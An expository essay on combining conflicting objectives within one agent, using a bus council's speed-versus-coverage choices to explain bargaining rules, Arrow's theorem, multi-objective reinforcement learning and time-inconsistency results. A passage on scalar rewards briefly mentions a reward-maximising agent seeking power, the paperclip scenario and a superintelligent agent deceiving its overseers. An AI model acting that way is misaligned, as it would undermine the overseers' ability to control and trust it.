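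Another possibility is to find two outcomes that Aneri would value exactly as much after the change as before it. They would fix the scale as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. Eating chocolate or vanilla ice cream doesn't provide two such outcomes, even though joining the police shouldn't affect how much she likes either flavor. A full description of any outcome includes her job, and as an officer she would value every outcome in which she is an officer more than she does now. At most, the difference in value between chocolate and vanilla stays constant when everything else is the same.

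That difference fixes the unit of the scale but not its zero. The unit would be enough for the council, because adding a constant to every coverage score raises the totals of all the plans equally. Aneri also needs the zero, because her choice determines whose values go into the average. The future officer's scores count only if she joins the police, so adding a constant to them favours one career over the other.

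Pettigrew's own solution, which he calls matching intervals, is to compare a change over time with a difference at one time. Aneri might judge that becoming an officer would change the value she puts on being an officer with chocolate ice cream by as much as the difference, for her present self, between being an officer with chocolate and being one with vanilla. Two judgements of this kind fix the zero and the unit. Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable to ask of people, because they only have to compare differences. He may be right, but Aneri still has to judge directly how her two scales compare, as the council does when it decides that two points of speed are worth three of coverage.

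### Bargaining between objectives

Bargaining theory can choose between options without a common scale. It treats the objectives like parties to a negotiation and measures what each would gain over a fallback, the outcome if they fail to agree. John Nash's rule picks the available lottery with the highest product of gains, (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the lottery's expected scores and d₁ and d₂ are the fallback's. The rule picks the same lottery if a planner multiplies every coverage score by ten, because every product rises tenfold, or adds a constant to every coverage score, because the constant cancels in the subtraction.

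If the fallback is the hopeless network Z, at (0, 0), Nash's rule selects a fair coin toss between A and B, or between E and B if the faster express plan E replaces A. As with the rule of equal scores, the weights that fit these choices change with the available options. They are equal before E replaces A, and 2 for speed and 3 for coverage afterward. Nash's rule also violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition because it multiplies expected scores.

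The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule. It finds the most that each objective could gain without pushing the other below the fallback, then picks the undominated lottery that gives both objectives the same fraction of their maximum gains. Suppose the council has A, B and a new plan G, which scores (5, 5). The maximum gain is 10 on each objective, so building G gives each one half of its maximum. Nash's rule also picks G.

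Then the planners withdraw B. Nash's rule still picks G. The highest available coverage score has fallen to 5, while the highest speed score is still 10, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now requires twice as much speed as coverage. The council builds A with a probability of one third and G otherwise, for expected scores of about 6.7 for speed and 3.3 for coverage. Coverage does worse because the planners withdrew a plan that the council had already decided against.

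Both rules need a fallback, which in a negotiation between people is whatever happens if the talks break down. Nothing similar happens when one agent's objectives conflict, so the council has to choose a fallback itself. It might choose having almost no buses, or last year's network. If last year's network scored (4, 0), then under Nash's rule the council would build A with a probability of 70% and B otherwise, for expected scores of (7, 3). The council no longer has to say how much coverage a point of speed is worth, but its choice of fallback may be no easier to justify.

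### Objectives that supply only rankings

An agent can often rank its options on each objective but can't say by how much one beats another. It could then choose between two options by counting the objectives on which each is better. Suppose three companies, J, K and L, bid to run the buses, and the council ranks them on speed, coverage and punctuality.

| Objective | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
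| Speed | L | K | J |
| Coverage | J | L | K |
| Punctuality | K | J | L |

K beats J on speed and punctuality, L beats K on speed and coverage, and J beats L on coverage and punctuality. Whichever company the council picks, another is better on two of the three objectives. The council's preferences are cyclic, so someone could exploit it with a money pump.

More detailed scores would not help a council that stretches them within each menu. *Statistical normalization methods* includes a proof, using rankings like these, that every narrow method can lead to cycles. When a menu has only two options, the better one on each objective gets 1 and the worse one gets 0, whatever their original scores, so adding up the stretched scores is the same as counting votes. Unequal weights don't prevent cycles. With weights of 0.4 for speed and 0.3 for each of the others, K beats J by 0.7 to 0.3, L beats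 K by the same margin, and J beats L by 0.6 to 0.4. But if the best, middle and worst bids on each objective score 2, 1 and 0 on fixed scales, the same weights give L a total of 1.1, K 1.0 and J 0.9, and the cycle disappears.

The mathematician Kenneth May suspected that people sometimes choose by majority among their own criteria. *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) describes how May tested this on 62 college students, using three hypothetical marriage partners, x, y and z. From best to worst, the order was x, y, z in intelligence; y, z, x in beauty; and z, x, y in wealth. The students saw the partners in pairs, at different times, and had to pick one from each pair. Seventeen students, or about 27%, chose x over y, y over z and z over x.

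All 17 students who chose in a circle went in the direction that majority rule predicts. If students had tossed a coin for each pair, about one in four would have chosen in a circle, so the percentage isn't striking by itself. But those circles would have gone in both directions about equally often.

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot reflect people's preferences "even to an approximation". This is a broad conclusion to draw from an experiment in which only 17 of the 62 students made circular choices. Some economists attributed the result to the fact that students could not say they were indifferent.

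The sociologist Arnold Rose later asked 74 students which of two crimes was more serious, for every pair from a list of 13, and repeated the test two months later. Moscati reports that Rose found 341 circular patterns the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90% of the first 341 did not recur. Rose attributed most of the circular patterns to carelessness. But he asked about a single criterion, seriousness, so his result is weak evidence about people whose criteria conflict.

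Later experiments had mixed results. In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, a study of choices between potential romantic partners, four models that excluded cycles all explained the choices better than four that allowed them. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed pairs of lotteries to encourage cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern. How often people's choices form cycles seems to depend heavily on the options they face.

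### Arrow's theorem within one agent

Majority rule is only one way to combine rankings, and a cleverer rule might seem able to avoid the circle. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), shows how little room there is for one. Arrow's subject was voters, but the mathematics is the same if an agent's criteria take their place. Suppose the agent has at least two criteria (but not infinitely many) and at least three options, and wants a rule that turns the criteria's rankings into an overall ranking. It might ask for four things:

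- Whatever rankings the criteria supply, the overall ranking is complete and transitive.
- If every criterion ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how each criterion ranks those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is not the same as von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence.
- No criterion is a dictator. A dictator is a criterion that settles the overall ranking of any two options it doesn't rank equally, whatever the others say.

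Arrow proved that no rule meets all four.

Majority rule fails because the majority's preferences form a circle. A council could instead rank plans by speed and use coverage only to break ties, but that would make speed a dictator. The council would give up any amount of coverage for the slightest gain in speed. This is a problem even inside one agent, where a dictator may sound less alarming than in a society because it oppresses nobody.

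Another well-known rule, the Borda count, violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Gustafsson's version, an option gets a point for each option that a criterion ranks below it and loses a point for each one ranked above it. With only plans A, B and C, every plan totals 0. Suppose the planners add plan D, at (3, 4), which C dominates. C's total rises to 1, A and B stay at 0, and D gets −1, so C now ranks first.

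A common scale removes the part of the third premise that limits the agent to rankings. A council with a common scale can compare A with C by noting that A is six points better on speed and four points worse on coverage. It still ignores every other plan, but it takes into account how much the two plans differ on each objective. Averaging with fixed positive weights on that scale meets the rest of Arrow's requirements.

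Measuring strength of preference on separate scales is not enough. When there are only two options, a planner can set the zero and unit of each scale so that the better option scores 1 and the worse one 0, and the scores then carry no more information than the ranking. To get more information from the scores, the planner needs a third option as a yardstick, such as the worst available plan or the fallback in a negotiation. That third option can change which of the other two the council prefers.

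*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post that classes both bargaining rules as normalisations, claims that no normalisation can respect dominance, avoid a dictator and be independent of irrelevant alternatives. To meet all three demands, the council must decide for itself how much coverage a point of speed is worth, and it can't work that out by studying each objective separately.

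## Why can an average miss the compromise option?

An averaging council will never build plan C, however it weights speed against coverage. If speed has a weight of w and coverage has a weight of 1 − w, plan A totals 10w, plan B totals 10(1 − w) and plan C totals 4. At least one of the weights is 0.5 or more, so A or B always totals at least 5. Yet neither A nor B dominates C, and C is the only plan that isn't worst on either objective.

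Averaging can still select a compromise that scores high enough relative to the extremes on either side. If C scored (6, 6), for example, it would have the highest total for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Dents in the front

On a graph of speed against coverage, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. Averaging picks the last available plan that this line touches as it slides up and to the right. That is A or B, or both if the weights are equal, but never C, because C lies below the line that joins A and B.

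Suppose the planners draw up many more mixed networks, so that the Pareto front becomes a curve that runs from B through C to A and sags towards the origin. A textbook, *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), explains that weighted sums can find every point on a front that bulges outwards, but only the two ends of one that sags like this. So if a council gradually shifts weight from coverage to speed, its choice jumps from B to A instead of moving along the curve. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) found the same pattern with a range of weights on an inward-curving front. The weighted sum selected only the endpoints, while three other kinds of scoring rule could select points in between.

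*Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) gives a general condition under which weighted sums can find the whole front. For the buses, we would start with the available scores and add every point that is worse than one of them on at least one objective and better on neither. If the resulting region has no dents, every undominated option maximises some weighted sum. The paper studies where to put material in a structure that should be both stiff and light. It cites evidence that the region does have dents in problems of this kind, so the difficulty is not limited to invented bus plans.

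Drawing lots between A and B would fill the dent, as in the fungibility theorem. But a town that will build only one network may not consider a coin toss a compromise.

### Is a single reward enough?

Computer scientists have used this geometry in a dispute about artificial intelligence. In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, which is usually a single number. David Silver and three co-authors proposed in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising such a reward could account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. They wrote that a single number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that some of the best trade-offs may lie in the dents of a Pareto front, where no set of weights would give them the highest score. They added that no single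 number can represent a lexicographic ordering, which puts one objective first and uses the next only to break ties.

The geometry supports only a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. It shows that a weighted sum can miss C, but a council could still pick C using single numbers, for example by scoring A and B at 0 and C at 4. Lexicographic orderings are a harder case for Silver and his co-authors, but such orderings violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, because no gain on the lower objective makes up for even the smallest risk to the higher one.

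Vamplew and colleagues have other arguments that don't depend on the shape of the front. An agent that receives a separate reward for each objective can learn about behaviour it has no use for yet, and can adapt quickly if its priorities change. Animals also seem to change the rate at which they trade one reward for another, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. (A defender of single rewards could answer that eating when hungry and eating when full are different outcomes, each with its own fixed score.)

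Vamplew and colleagues' remaining argument is about safety. Silver and his co-authors imagine an agent that gets a reward for each round pebble it collects, and so learns to use tools, persuade people to help and even build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues find this strikingly similar to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips. They prefer an agent that keeps its objectives separate and can recognise when it doesn't know how to trade them off. If a parrot got loose in an automated factory, for example, such an agent could shut down or ask a human what to do. They concede that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers.

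### What it costs to insist on C

Suppose Northam's town council wants a rule that favours compromises, so it maximises the lower of its two expected scores. Two builders have made equally good bids, and the council will toss a coin for the contract. If the coin lands heads, the winning builder can build A or C. If it lands tails, the other builder wins and can build B or C. Before the toss, the council can choose among four policies.

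| Policy | Expected speed, coverage | Lower expected score |
|---|---|---|
| A on heads, B on tails | (5, 5) | 5 |
| C on heads, C on tails | (4, 4) | 4 |
| A on heads, C on tails | (7, 2) | 2 |
| C on heads, B on tails | (2, 7) | 2 |

Northam decides to build A on heads and B on tails. The coin lands heads. A's lower score is 0 and C's is 4, so Northam changes its mind and builds C. If the coin had landed tails, it would have chosen C over B for the same reason. By following its rule at each point, Northam gets (4, 4) however the coin lands, which is worse on both objectives than the expected scores of (5, 5) under its original policy.

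Northam may foresee this, but it will still prefer C after the toss, so it needs something to bind it to the original policy. It would even accept any loss smaller than one point on each objective in exchange for a contract that did so.

The nearby town of Denby also favours compromises. It scores each finished network by the lower of its speed and coverage, and maximises the expected value of that score. A and B score 0 and C scores 4. Building A on heads and B on tails is therefore worth 0, building C either way is worth 4, and each of the other two policies is worth 2. Denby plans to build C, and still wants to after the coin lands. It is an expected utility agent, like the council that multiplied each outcome's speed by its coverage.

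But Denby turns down a gamble that would raise both its expected scores. It would do so even if A scored (1,000, 0) and B scored (0, 1,000), giving the coin toss expected scores of (500, 500). Denby therefore violates ex-ante Pareto, the premise of Harsanyi's theorem that applies dominance to expected scores. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish this from the ex-post version, which applies once the uncertainty is resolved. Denby nearly meets the ex-post version, since it never prefers a dominated network, but it is indifferent between (4, 4) and (4, 9). It could break such ties by adding a small fraction of the total to each network's score.

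### Before or after the average

Northam averages over the coin toss and then takes the lower score, while Denby takes the lower score and then averages. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent receives a separate reward for each objective, researchers call Northam's method scalarised expected returns (SER) and Denby's expected scalarised returns (ESR). *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) writes SER as u(E[p]) and ESR as E[u(p)], where p is the list of payoffs and u turns that list into one number. The paper proves that the two criteria are equivalent if u is linear, so an averaging council never has to choose between them.

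With other formulas, the choice can matter a great deal. In an example from *AETDICE* (2026), an agent has two extreme actions and one in the middle, and u is the sum of the logarithms of its two payoffs, which ranks payoffs in the same order as their product. Under SER, the best policy is a fair coin toss between the extremes, because the product of its expected payoffs is 25, compared with 9 for either extreme alone. Under ESR, the best policy is always to take the middle action. An agent with unequal linear weights would choose one of the extremes.

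The right criterion depends on whether the agent cares about the average result or each result. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with commuters choosing between a train and a taxi that costs four times as much and takes a third of the time. A commuter who has a monthly budget and wants to be on time at least 75% of the time can take the taxi on some days and the train on others, so SER is appropriate. A commuter who must never be late has to judge each trip separately, as in ESR.

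*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) points out that agents often carry out a policy only once, although researchers at the time focused almost entirely on policies for repeated use. A patient usually has a course of treatment once, and a town that builds one bus network is in much the same position, so Denby's criterion seems to suit the town better than Northam's.

*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes another possibility: applying u at every step and adding up the results. Suppose a town can change its network once a year and plans for two years. If it runs the express network and then the local one, its totals are (10, 10). If it runs C for both years, its totals are (8, 8). A council that compares plans by their lower total alternates between express and local, because 10 is more than 8. A council that takes the lower score each year and adds the two gets 0 from alternating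 and 8 from C, so it chooses C. Neither plan involves chance, but the council must still decide whether a good year for coverage makes up for a bad one.

### The space trader

Software agents can make Northam's mistake. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) describes a trader that must deliver a shipment to another planet and bring back the payment. The trader wants to spend as little time as possible, provided that the whole trip has at least an 88% chance of success. On each leg it can take a slow route that always succeeds, a faster route with a 90% chance of success, or a teleporter that takes no time and has an 85% chance of success. If it does not choose routes at random, its best policy is to go out by the faster route and return by the slow one, which gives a 90% chance of success and takes 14.5 units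 of time on average.

An agent that decides one leg at a time misses the best policy. When it reaches the other planet, it takes the fast route home, because that route meets the 88% requirement and saves time. The whole trip can then meet the requirement only if the agent takes the slow route out. The agent still succeeds 90% of the time, but its trips take 19.9 units on average. Weighted sums also miss the best policy, because it lies in a concave part of the Pareto front.

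The trader can't work out what risk to take on the way home from its present position alone, because the answer depends on how often it would have failed to get there. A record of its past rewards doesn't help, because it contains nothing about the trips that failed. Vamplew and colleagues consider several solutions. ESR avoids the inconsistency, but it requires every trip to succeed, so the trader takes the slow route both ways, which takes 22 units of time. The trader could instead choose its routes at random before it leaves. If it has a 65% chance of teleporting out and returning by the slow route, and otherwise takes the slow route both ways, it succeeds 90.25% of the time and takes 13.225 units on average. This is better on both objectives than the best policy that doesn't use chance, although some users may prefer a more consistent result. An algorithm that compares whole policies,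 rather than single steps, also avoids the problem.

### Three demands that conflict

A council might want to meet all of these demands:

- If one policy has higher expected scores than another on every objective, the council prefers it.
- The council is consistent over time, so it still wants to carry out its chosen policy after the coin has landed.
- The council builds C when the alternative is A, and also when the alternative is B.

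The council can't meet all three conditions. Suppose it builds C whether the coin lands heads or tails. If it is consistent over time, it must have favoured that policy before the toss. But building A on heads and B on tails has higher expected scores on both objectives, so the council should have preferred that.

Northam gives up consistency over time, and Denby gives up some gains in expectation. An averaging council gives up C, because no weight on speed makes it prefer C to both A and B. It prefers C to A only if the weight is below 0.4, and C to B only if the weight is above 0.6. The conflict arises for any rule that favours C over both alternatives, not just for one that takes the lower score.

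Economists have known of similar results for decades. Myerson (1981) proved in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* that a social choice rule must be utilitarian if it is Pareto optimal and meets a linearity condition. He interpreted this condition in terms of whether society assesses welfare before or after uncertainty resolves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proof by Peter Hammond (1988) that agents who don't maximise expected utility are either inconsistent over time or non-consequentialist, which roughly means that they consider more than the outcomes they can still bring about.

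### Possible replies

Northam could stick to its policy, which philosophers call resolute choice. It would build A when the coin landed heads, even though its rule now favoured C, and its expected scores would be (5, 5) as planned. But Northam would have trouble justifying this to residents who live nowhere near a stop, because it could tell them only that coverage would have been excellent if the coin had landed tails.

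Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state a condition called sequential consistency, which rules out resolute choice of this kind. It requires that what an agent should do after some history does not depend on pasts that never happened. Sequential consistency follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, but they think it is much harder to reject than independence.

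They also show that an agent violates sequential consistency if it maximises one expected score subject to a limit on another. For example, suppose a council maximises expected speed but requires expected coverage of at least 4. Offered A or C, it builds C, because A has no coverage. Now suppose it will toss a coin and must build B if the coin lands tails. Planning to build A on heads gives expected scores of (5, 5), and planning to build C gives (2, 7). Both plans meet the limit, so the council chooses the faster one, which builds A. Once the coin has landed heads, however, it prefers C.

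Another reply is that the council should count what each objective has already received. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, observe that an agent trying to raise its lowest total may need to know how much of each reward it has had. This works well for the town that plans for two years, because a year of express buses gives it a good reason to run local ones next. It doesn't help Northam, because when the coin lands heads neither objective has received anything. Coverage has only had a 50% chance of getting plan B. A fair chance may matter to a child who didn't get the sweet, but it doesn't bring any resident closer to a bus stop. If Northam counts that lost chance as a benefit to coverage, it is relying on resolute choice again.

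Denby would deny that the coin toss is an improvement. Nobody will ride on a network that scores (5, 5), whereas the town could build C. A defender of averaging can answer that the scores already take risk into account, so the coin toss is better than C on each objective taken alone. If Denby still refuses the coin toss, it must care about something that neither score measures, such as having speed and coverage in the same network.

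In that case, Denby has a third objective, balance, which equals the lower of the other two scores. With equal weights of 1, A and B total 10 each and C totals 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. The coin toss between A and B totals 10, because both outcomes score 0 on balance. An averaging council therefore chooses C and is consistent over time. It also accepts every gain in expectation on all three objectives, since moving from C to the coin toss is no longer such a gain.

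This seems to be the best reply for a council that really wants C. As with food and water, the list of objectives left out something the agent cared about. A council that cares only about speed and coverage still faces the conflict, but it has little reason to insist on C. A regional authority that built networks for 100 towns and cared only about the regional totals would get about 500 points on each objective by tossing a coin in every town, but only 400 by building C everywhere.

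### Which tasks a single reward can express

A designer may have several Markovian rewards, which depend only on the agent's current state and action, and a task that ranks all policies by their expected totals on those rewards. A theorem by Skalse and Abate implies that if any single Markovian reward produces the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

The proof has four steps.

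1. Describe each policy by a list of numbers, one for each combination of state and action. Each number measures how often the policy leads to that combination, with later visits counting for less. The expected total of any reward is then a linear function of the list.
2. Suppose a single reward ranks the policies as the task does. If two policies have the same expected totals on all the original rewards, the task ranks them equally, so they also have the same expected total on the single reward.
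3. The lists that policies can produce fill a region without gaps. Because all the totals are linear, what holds inside this region also holds in the flat space around it.
4. So the single reward's total can't change unless at least one of the original totals changes. A linear function with this property is a weighted sum of the original totals.

Skalse and Abate compare their result to Harsanyi's theorem, but their result covers only the lotteries that an agent's policies can produce in a given environment. They also don't assume that the task respects dominance, so some weights could be zero or negative.

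The theorem depends on what counts as expressing a task. If a task were a single desired policy, a Markovian reward could express it whenever that policy was deterministic and depended only on the current state. Skalse and Abate instead require the reward to rank every policy correctly, because an agent in a complex environment will rarely find the best policy, and the reward must then correctly order the imperfect ones the agent does find. The theorem also requires the single reward to use the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting conditions and discount rate as the original problem.

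Under these assumptions, no Markovian reward can express Northam's aim of maximising the lower of its expected scores, unless one objective has the lower score under every policy. Apart from similar trivial cases, a Markovian reward also cannot express the aims of putting one objective strictly first, maximising the number of objectives that reach a threshold, or maximising one objective once another has reached its threshold.

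The theorem still allows a single reward to select C. Suppose Denby can also build network Z, which scores (0, 0). A lottery with a 40% chance of A, a 40% chance of B and a 20% chance of Z has expected scores of (4, 4), the same as C. Denby prefers C to the lottery, so its ranking doesn't depend on expected scores alone and isn't a task in the theorem's sense. Yet a reward of 4 for C and 0 for everything else fully expresses that ranking.

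If Denby's choice extended over several years, a Markovian reward might no longer be enough. An agent with such a reward always has a best policy that doesn't depend on the past, but an agent that wants to raise the lower of its two final totals may need to remember the totals so far. A designer could solve this by recording them in the agent's state and giving the reward at the end, but the theorem would no longer apply because the states would be different. Bowling and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for an agent that wants its total reward to vary less. Such records would not help Northam, whose ranking depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, because they include only what did happen.

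## What goes wrong when the objectives differ in patience or in beliefs?

An agent that averages its objectives' scores has the same preferences in the third year as in the first, provided the scores don't change over time. But agents often care less about a benefit the longer they have to wait for it. Economists describe this with a discount factor, the number by which an agent multiplies a benefit's value for each period of delay. If the objectives have different discount factors, averaging them with fixed weights can make the agent's preferences inconsistent over time.

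Suppose the government offers the council a grant of $1 million now or $1.5 million in a year. Each million is worth one point of speed and one point of coverage, and the council weights the two equally. It is patient about coverage, with a discount factor of 0.9, and impatient about speed, with a discount factor of 0.1.

| Grant | Coverage | Speed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
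| $1.5 million in one year | 1.35 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| $1 million in one year | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| $1.5 million in two years | 1.215 | 0.015 | 0.615 |

The council prefers $1 million now to $1.5 million in a year. But if both grants come a year later, it prefers the larger one. So if it were due to receive $1 million next year, it would pay a small fee to get $1.5 million the year after instead. A year later, it would pay another fee to switch back and end up with its original grant, less two fees.

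The ranking of grants under each objective stays the same over time. A council that cared only about coverage would always wait for the larger grant, and one that cared only about speed never would. But the relative weight of the two objectives changes. When a year passes, the coverage score of every future grant rises by about 11%, while its speed score rises tenfold. Neither change would affect the choices of a council with only that objective, but when the scores are averaged, speed counts nine times as much against coverage as it did before. This council therefore becomes inconsistent just by averaging, whereas Northam became inconsistent by insisting on a compromise.

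### The procrastinator

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example called the "Procrastinator's Peril". Every day an agent chooses between work and play. Play scores 0.5 a day, with a discount factor of 0.5 because the agent cares much less about playing tomorrow than today. Work scores 0.3 a day, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the discounted scores for both objectives.

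| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. From today's point of view, playing tomorrow is worth 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth 0.27, so the agent intends to work. But when tomorrow comes, play is worth 0.5 and work is worth 0.3, so the agent plays and puts off work again. It ends up playing every day, which is the plan it ranked last.

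Pitis proves that the problem isn't limited to adding up scores. The theorem asks for a method of combining objectives that meets four requirements:

- The preferences for each objective, and the agent's overall preferences, satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- They are also consistent over time.
- If two prospects are equally good on every objective, the agent is indifferent between them.
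- The method works whatever the objectives' preferences are, including their discount factors, and every objective can make a difference to the result.

The third requirement is weaker than ex-ante Pareto because it allows negative weights. Pitis chose it partly so that an agent serving several people could oppose the wishes of a sociopath among them.

No method meets all four requirements if the agent has at least three policies to choose from, none of which is a random mixture of the other two. The proof compares two plans that start with the same step and then differ.

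1. By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent's overall value is a weighted sum of the values for its objectives. The weights, w₁ and w₂, are the same before and after the first step.
2. Consistency over time implies that a plan's value is the reward for its first step plus a discount factor times the value of the rest. This is true of each objective, with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and of the agent overall, with some discount factor γ.
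3. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between the two continuations on each objective. Discounting each objective and then adding gives an overall difference of w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂. Adding first and then discounting gives γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂). The two must be equal.
4. If the continuations differ only on the first objective, D₂ is zero, so γ must equal γ₁. If they differ only on the second, γ must equal γ₂. Both can be true only if the objectives have the same discount factor.

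### Weights that depend on the past

Pitis proposes that the agent fix this by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after each step. The procrastinator's weights start at 1 for both play and work, and on the second day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. A day's play now counts for 0.25 and a day's work for 0.27, just as the agent expected when it made its plan, so the agent chooses work. Likewise, after a year the council weights coverage over speed by 9 to 1, so it waits for the larger grant.

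The agent's combined reward is no longer Markovian in the original states, but the agent can account for the past by storing only one extra number for each objective. If the discount factors are constant, it only needs to know how long ago it started.

A more serious problem is that the agent's preferences on the first day determine what it does forever. After ten days, play has only about 0.3% as much weight as work. The agent never plays again, even if on the hundredth day it would enjoy playing as much as it did on the first. Pitis compares the agent at different times to successive generations, who should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences, and sees this as a strong case against using consistency over time to settle long-run policy.

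Giving every generation a positive weight does not solve the problem, because if there are infinitely many generations and their scores are bounded, some finite number of early ones still determine the outcome. If the agent instead ignores time and chooses the best fixed policy, it will work every day, even though playing on the first day would raise that day's value from 3.00 to 3.20 without making any later day worse.

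The repair also does not determine the agent's own discount factor. The theorem sets the ratio between the weights but not their overall size, which matters when the agent compares situations with different histories. The agent could use the highest discount factor among its objectives, or make the weights add up to one at each step. Pitis calls this choice a normative question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

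Pitis suggests a compromise called "historical discounting", in which the agent gradually forgets its earlier preferences. At each step it updates its weights as before, then mixes them with the weights it would have if it started afresh. A number η between 0 and 1 determines how much the past counts. In one example, the agent comes to value playing once every ten days.

| η | What the agent does | Value on the first day |
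|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

When η is 0.98, the agent eventually acts on its new preferences and loses only 0.002 by the standards of the first day. It is not perfectly consistent over time, but in this example perfect consistency would mean ignoring a real change in what it values.

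### Objectives with their own forecasts

Pitis points out that Harsanyi's theorem also assumes every objective uses the same probabilities. This is reasonable for a fair coin, but it fails if an agent gets its expected scores from sources that make different forecasts.

Suppose the council has a speed office and a coverage office, and each estimates how a proposal would affect its own objective. A developer offers the council a deal whose effects depend on whether a new stadium goes ahead. If it does, speed gains 10 points and coverage loses 10. If it doesn't, the reverse happens. The speed office thinks the stadium has a 90% chance of going ahead, and the coverage office thinks the chance is 10%. Each office therefore expects its own objective to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points.

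A council that averages these estimates expects to gain 8 points. But the changes to the two objectives cancel out whether or not the stadium goes ahead. If the developer also takes one point from each objective, both offices still expect a gain of 7, so the council accepts, and its average score is certain to fall by one point. Unequal weights would not prevent this, because the developer could change the stakes until the weighted gains and losses cancelled out again.

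The council is acting as if speed mattered nine times as much as coverage when the stadium goes ahead, and coverage nine times as much as speed when it doesn't. If its values really changed with events, its choices could be coherent. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* shows that this kind of agent can meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and respect every unanimous preference. But its choices no longer reveal what it believes, because thinking an event is likely has the same effect on them as caring strongly about what happens in that event. Mongin therefore doubts that this is a real solution. But the stadium makes no difference to how much this council cares about buses. Once it knows whether the stadium is going ahead, it will weight speed and coverage equally and wish it had refused the deal.

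### No average of the forecasts will do

The council could try to compromise by finding a single forecast and a single utility function that respect whatever its two offices agree on. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that if two expected utility agents differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, any expected utility agent that respects all their shared preferences must have exactly the same preferences as one of them. They assumed that the value of an outcome does not depend on which event produces it. In a later paper, *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, they found that when values can depend on events, compromises are possible only under very restrictive conditions.

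In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) proved a similar result for larger groups. He assumed that every member of the group, and the observer who combines their preferences, satisfies Leonard Savage's axioms, which imply that an agent maximises expected utility using its own subjective probabilities. He also assumed that the observer prefers one option to another whenever all the members do.

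In Mongin's later version of the result, if no member's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant, the observer must adopt one member's probabilities. If no member's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others', the observer must adopt one member's utility function. If both conditions hold, the observer must take both from the same member. Even copying one member fails if the observer must also prefer any option that some members prefer and none opposes, because the copied member may be indifferent.

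The council's case shows why, by reasoning much like the proof about discount factors. When a bet affects only speed, the coverage office is indifferent, so the council must follow the speed office and give the stadium a 90% chance. But it must give the stadium a 10% chance when a bet affects only coverage. It can't hold both probabilities at once, so it must give one objective no weight.

Replacing exact probabilities with ranges helps only if the ranges overlap. Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon (2016) studied agents that have a range of probabilities and prefer one option to another only if it does better throughout the range. If the speed office's range for the stadium is 40% to 90% and the coverage office's is 10% to 50%, the council can respect both by using probabilities between 40% and 50%. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*,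 also allows some probabilities to be more plausible than others. The council then has to ignore an office unless both find the same probability most plausible, so it would have to ignore one even if their best estimates were 50% and 51%.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

These theorems require an agent to accept whatever its objectives agree on. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that such agreement should not count when it rests on conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country with old traditions, whose people all want a bridge to a richer, fast-growing neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end their traditional way of life, which they dislike. Others value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without changing much.

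An international organisation is ready to pay for the bridge if the people agree. Mongin argues that the organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to build. A preference alone does not give anyone else a reason to act, and here the reasons behind the preferences conflict. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the organisation needs some other way to decide.

It may seem paternalistic to set aside the wishes of a whole country, but the council can't wrong its objectives in this way.

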